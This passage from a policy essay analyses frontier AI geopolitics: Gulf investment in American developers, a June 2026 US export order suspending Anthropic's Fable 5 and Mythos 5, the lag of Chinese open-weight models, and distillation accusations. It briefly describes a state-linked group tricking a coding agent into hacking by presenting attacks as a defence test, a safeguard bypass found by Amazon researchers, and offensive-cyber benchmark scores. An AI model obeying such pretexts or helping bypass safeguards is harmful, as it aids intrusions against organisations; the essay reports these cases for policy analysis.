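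The timing is consistent with an attempt to buy influence, but it does not show that any such attempt succeeded. The US government did not give G42 its first large chip authorisation until November 2025, a delay that is hard to reconcile with a simple exchange of money for chips. However, a payment can win goodwill and access without an explicit bargain, and the administration had other reasons to favour the UAE that would have led to much the same decisions. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

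### Whether the companies need Gulf money

One reply to these worries is that AI companies can get money elsewhere. This was debatable in July 2025, but by the end of 2026 it was plainly true of Anthropic. Its stock-market listing and a private sale of shares on the same day brought in $107 billion, more than the $100 billion Amodei had hoped to find in the whole Middle East. About $2 billion of that went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares, judging by the figures in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell 155 million more shares than planned, at a price above its original range. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names the buyers in the private sale, all technology companies from outside the Gulf.

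Anthropic has also spent little of what it raised. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, it had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. With hindsight, it could almost certainly have managed without MGX and QIA. Amodei's judgement in 2025 was not foolish, though, because the company had far less revenue then and could not know how much investors would offer. Unspent money is also useful, because a cloud provider is more willing to reserve capacity for a customer that can clearly pay.

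The need for capital could return. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and at that rate, matching those commitments would take 13 years of revenue. Anthropic is counting on revenue growth, continued investor enthusiasm, or both. The Nasdaq fell more than 11 per cent between early October and the listing. If private investors became reluctant to invest, a sovereign fund willing to keep buying would have much more leverage than it had in 2026.

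OpenAI is closer to that position. It is not expected to list its shares before 2027, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that it was hurrying to sign up investors for another private round before Anthropic's listing. Its revenue has grown from $2 billion a month in March 2026 to a reported annual rate of $50 billion in October, which should attract many investors. But MGX could still invest in the next round or decline to, and OpenAI has a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

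Another reply is that investors have their own money at risk. QIA first bought into Anthropic at a valuation of $183 billion, and the listing valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, so QIA would lose part of a large gain if it harmed the company. Most early investors also cannot threaten to sell at once, because they agreed to hold their shares for up to 180 days, or up to a year if they own more than 0.5 per cent. The American government could also freeze a foreign state's shares in a serious dispute, as it froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022, so owning shares in American companies gives Washington some leverage over the Gulf states.

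This exposure makes open hostility unlikely but does little to stop an investor from asking for small favours. Quartz lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among MGX's holdings, so MGX can also risk disappointing one of them and put its next investment into a competitor.

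## Access to frontier models

A state that owns shares in an AI developer must still become a customer to run the developer's models. A developer can cut off a customer within hours, but nobody can recall a delivered chip, so selling access to a model should leave the seller with more leverage than selling chips. The advantage is smaller in practice because Chinese developers publish models that are only a few months behind the best American ones, and anyone can keep a copy.

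### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from buying its services before September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Some Chinese companies got access anyway through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally closed that route by barring any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country Anthropic does not serve.

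Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want and wherever they work. It warned that a subsidiary abroad could use Anthropic's models to build products that end up serving China's military, or train its own models on those models' answers and then compete with American companies. Anthropic is one of those companies, so this last reason is partly commercial.

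Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was then running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4 to 6 per cent of it, which is substantial but affordable. The ban does not cover the Gulf monarchies, which are also closed autocracies and whose funds have invested in the company.

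OpenAI does not offer its products in China either, and according to Dawn, their absence spurred the growth of Chinese models. But the Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT, so domestic developers would have had a protected market whatever the American companies decided.

A ban based on ownership works only if the developer knows who its customers are. In the same month, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group passed the attack off to the model as a test of defences and left it to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. This account comes from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was. Anthropic could see the group's activity because it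 went through the company's servers, whereas no developer would have noticed if the group had run a model on its own chips.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their software. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos models through the programme.

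Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

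Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds for the controls. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it says a requirement covering every foreigner, regardless of country, is unprecedented.

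The order had the same legal weakness as the later rule on rented chips, because BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

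The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor flaws, all of them already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several, including China's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did not keep this ability from attackers, who could already download a model that had it, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive for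 the order, a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that report rests on a single source.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore that model to a set of American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The department lifted the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government at that point over access to Mythos for Glasswing's foreign partners, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

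### What the withdrawal showed about leverage

The order showed that Washington can cut off access to a model worldwide in an evening, whatever the developer wants. A foreign customer therefore depends on both the developer and the US government, with which it has no contract. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not cover this case, because the supplier had not failed and could do nothing to restore the service.

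The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 were a poor test of whether such a threat wins concessions from a foreign state, because Washington demanded nothing from one. The concessions came from Anthropic, and the Commerce Department dropped the requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models, staff to work with them and a significant allocation of computing power. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

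The order also affected more people than a real threat would need to. It hurt American users because Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of people by nationality. Cutting off one known customer, such as a ministry or a state oil company, would take a few minutes and affect nobody else. Washington could therefore carry out the threat against a Gulf government more easily than the June episode suggests.

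But every customer saw the order, including those Washington did not want to threaten. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion encourages customers to leave, and that repeated coercion makes them leave sooner. They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. China, Russia and America's European allies together paid tens of billions of dollars for their own systems, BeiDou, GLONASS and Galileo, rather than rely on GPS.

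A little arithmetic shows why one withdrawal can change so many customers' plans. Let q be the chance that a customer loses access in a given year, L its loss if it has no fallback, l its loss if it has one, and F the yearly cost of keeping the fallback ready. The fallback is worth paying for when:

q > F/(L − l)

Suppose a hypothetical ministry would lose $50 million in a cut-off without a fallback and $10 million with one, and the fallback costs $2 million a year. Buying the fallback makes sense if the ministry thinks the chance of a cut-off in a given year is above 5 per cent. Few customers had reason to put the chance that high before June 2026. After that, 5 per cent was no longer far-fetched, and a fallback became worth buying for many of them at once.

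Demonstrating the power therefore raises Washington's leverage at first, because the next threat is more believable and customers still have no fallback. The leverage shrinks once they install one. In the bargaining model, a usable substitute raised the buyer's share from 35 to 45 even if the buyer never used it. Replacing an AI model is much cheaper than building a chip industry, because someone else has already trained the substitute and gives it away. Moonshot AI recommends running its Kimi K3 model on 64 or more linked chips. Sixty-four Nvidia H200s, at about $30,000 each, cost around $2 million before networking and electricity. A government with many users would need far more, but Woodward and Rogoyski still estimate the cost of a national system for running such models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

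It is less clear how many customers have left. CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are now looking to less erratic suppliers. Niels Provos, who led security teams at Google and Stripe, said in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the ban encouraged companies to adopt cheap Chinese open-weight models. Both claims are plausible, but customers can consider other suppliers without leaving. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which began on the day Fable 5 returned. Many organisations have probably kept their first supplier and added a second, which weakens American leverage without visibly reducing American revenue.

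Relying on Chinese models also carries some risk. Beijing could stop its developers from publishing future models, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and keep enough chips to run them. The US government evidently sees a danger in depending on one developer for its own AI. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

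### OpenAI and ADNOC

In November 2026 OpenAI and G42 agreed to supply ADNOC, the UAE's state oil company. After June, ADNOC had good reason to consider that Washington might send OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received. The effect on ADNOC would depend mostly on where the models run.

If OpenAI's models run on its own servers outside the UAE, OpenAI can immediately end service to ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. If OpenAI runs them in a G42 data centre in Abu Dhabi, it can still lock ADNOC out, but G42's staff might copy the weights. If ADNOC had its own copy, neither OpenAI nor Washington could cut it off. OpenAI is very unlikely to hand over a copy, since the weights are its most valuable property. American rules might not prevent it from doing so, because the licence requirement for exporting unpublished weights ended with the AI Diffusion Rule, but Washington could still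 impose a new one by letter.

OpenAI would lose much more than ADNOC's fees if ADNOC were cut off. The government that owns ADNOC also hosts OpenAI's largest planned foreign data centre, and its fund MGX owns shares in OpenAI. OpenAI would therefore be slow to drop ADNOC on its own initiative, and would probably lobby against an order to do so.

ADNOC could also use DeepSeek's models, which Saudi Aramco already runs in its own data centre in Dammam. Summarising reports or answering engineers' questions about a manual does not require the newest model. For work like this, the agreement gives the UAE little control over frontier AI and gives Washington little leverage over the UAE.

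### How far behind the open-weight models are

Chinese developers publish their models as a strategy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China has concentrated on spreading cheap models close to the frontier because it recognizes its own limits, which result largely from American export controls. A buyer refused access to frontier models would use these instead.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. By this measure, a buyer refused an American model loses a few months of progress. Being refused American chips can set it back years. A buyer that uses an open-weight model instead still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than it would need to train one.

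These figures may somewhat understate the lag. Developers know which tests researchers use, and a model can do better on familiar tests than on new work. American companies also restrict access to some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the lag can be longer when measured against the best existing model rather than the best one on sale.

Kimi K3 is the most closely studied case. Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In another, it attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take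 a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the results as Woodward and Rogoyski report them.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for the best earlier open-weight model |
| Flaws that let it run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable closed models |
| Steps completed on the network, on average | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 for the leading American models |
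| Attempts that completed the whole network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest closed models |

Kimi K3 was thus well ahead of earlier open-weight models and well behind the American ones. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the closed models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table implies. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. Ten attempts are also very few, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is the more reliable result.

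Taken at face value, a success rate of one in ten is worth more to an attacker than it sounds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

That is about the same as one attempt with a leading American model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full run on a similar test at about £65 in early 2026. But real defenders would notice some of the failed attempts, and the centre found current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. Repeating attempts would also not help with a flaw that the model cannot exploit at all, which is where Kimi K3 fell furthest short.

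### When a few months matter

A model that summarises contracts well today will summarise them just as well after a better one appears. An office needs a model that is good enough for the job, and many already are. It also takes months to train staff and connect a new model to existing systems, so few offices use the latest model fully before its successor arrives. Offices therefore lose very little by using an open-weight model that is four months behind the frontier.

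In cyber operations, a model's usefulness depends on which models the other side has. If a new model can find a flaw that no earlier model could, a defender who gets the model first can repair the flaw before an attacker gets an equal model four months later. If the attacker gets it first, those four months may be enough to break into a network and stay there. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, so even a short head start could affect a lot of software.

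Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this race into a model. Attackers get an adequate substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year, and the defenders whom the developer has chosen to help finish protecting their systems at a rate of μ per year. A head start is useful only if a defender finishes before an attacker finds a substitute and before everyone gets the model, which happens after a period τ. With constant rates, the chance of this is:

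μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If λ = 0.95, Commey's illustrative figure for sophisticated attackers, and an equally good open-weight model appears after four months (τ = 1/3), defenders who need two months on average (μ = 6) have a 78 per cent chance of finishing in time. Defenders who need six months (μ = 2) have a 42 per cent chance, which rises to 56 per cent if the open-weight model takes seven months to appear. None of these rates was measured, but the example shows that the difference between four months and seven can matter a good deal, and that the speed of repairs matters even more.

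Commey also shows how withholding a model can backfire, since it delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. An intelligence service might steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a hospital's security team would go without. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a restriction leaves defenders without the capability for longer than attackers. The June order had this defect, since it took Mythos away from institutions in allied countries that were using it to repair their software. Publishing a model is not necessarily better, because it also helps the many less skilled attackers who could never have found a substitute.

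Refusing authoritarian states access to a frontier model hinders them most in offensive cyber operations, and perhaps in other contests where a small advantage over an opponent decides the result. It does little to prevent routine surveillance, such as sorting through intercepted messages, because a downloaded model is good enough for that.

### Training on American models' answers

American developers say that Chinese models lag theirs by so little partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation against three Chinese developers, saying they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000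 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders largely have to trust the attribution. Anthropic also had a motive for making it, because it was campaigning for tighter controls on China. But Anthropic runs the servers and can count the requests, so its totals are probably more reliable than its claims about who sent them.

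DeepSeek answered OpenAI's charge in September 2025, in material published with a Nature paper. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is believable, since such text is common online. It would mean that some imitation is unintentional. The reply came before Anthropic's accusation, so it does not address it.

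In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Anthropic attributes 16 times that many exchanges to MiniMax and less than a fifth as many to DeepSeek. MiniMax could therefore have gained a lot, but DeepSeek's alleged share looks too small to explain a leading model, unless it chose the questions very well. These comparisons don't account for how useful the answers were.

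A developer can catch up only so far by training on another model's answers. It still needs a strong model of its own to start from, and collected answers can replace only a small part of the data and computing power needed to build one. It also needs access to the model it wants to copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worst at exploiting flaws, an ability that American developers had mostly kept behind safeguards or restricted to trusted partners. This result would be expected if Moonshot had relied on American models' answers for other abilities, but it could also reflect an ordinary lag on the hardest task.

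Chinese models are therefore only partly independent of American technology. Chinese engineers design and train them, and American developers have learned from DeepSeek's published research. But most of the leading Chinese models seem to have been trained on American chips, and some may have been trained on answers from American models. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, in Politis, called it "a gift to China" to ban Fable while selling China the chips to develop its own version.

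How Chinese developers built their models does not matter to a buyer in the Gulf, since a downloaded model works just as well if its developer broke Anthropic's terms, but it matters a great deal for American policy towards China. If those developers depend heavily on American chips and on answers from American models, the four-month lag reflects controls that they could evade, and stricter controls might lengthen it. The next generation of models will provide some evidence. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented chips in 2027 and still publish models four months behind American ones, they needed American help less than their accusers think. A lag of a year or more would suggest that their earlier models owed much to American help.
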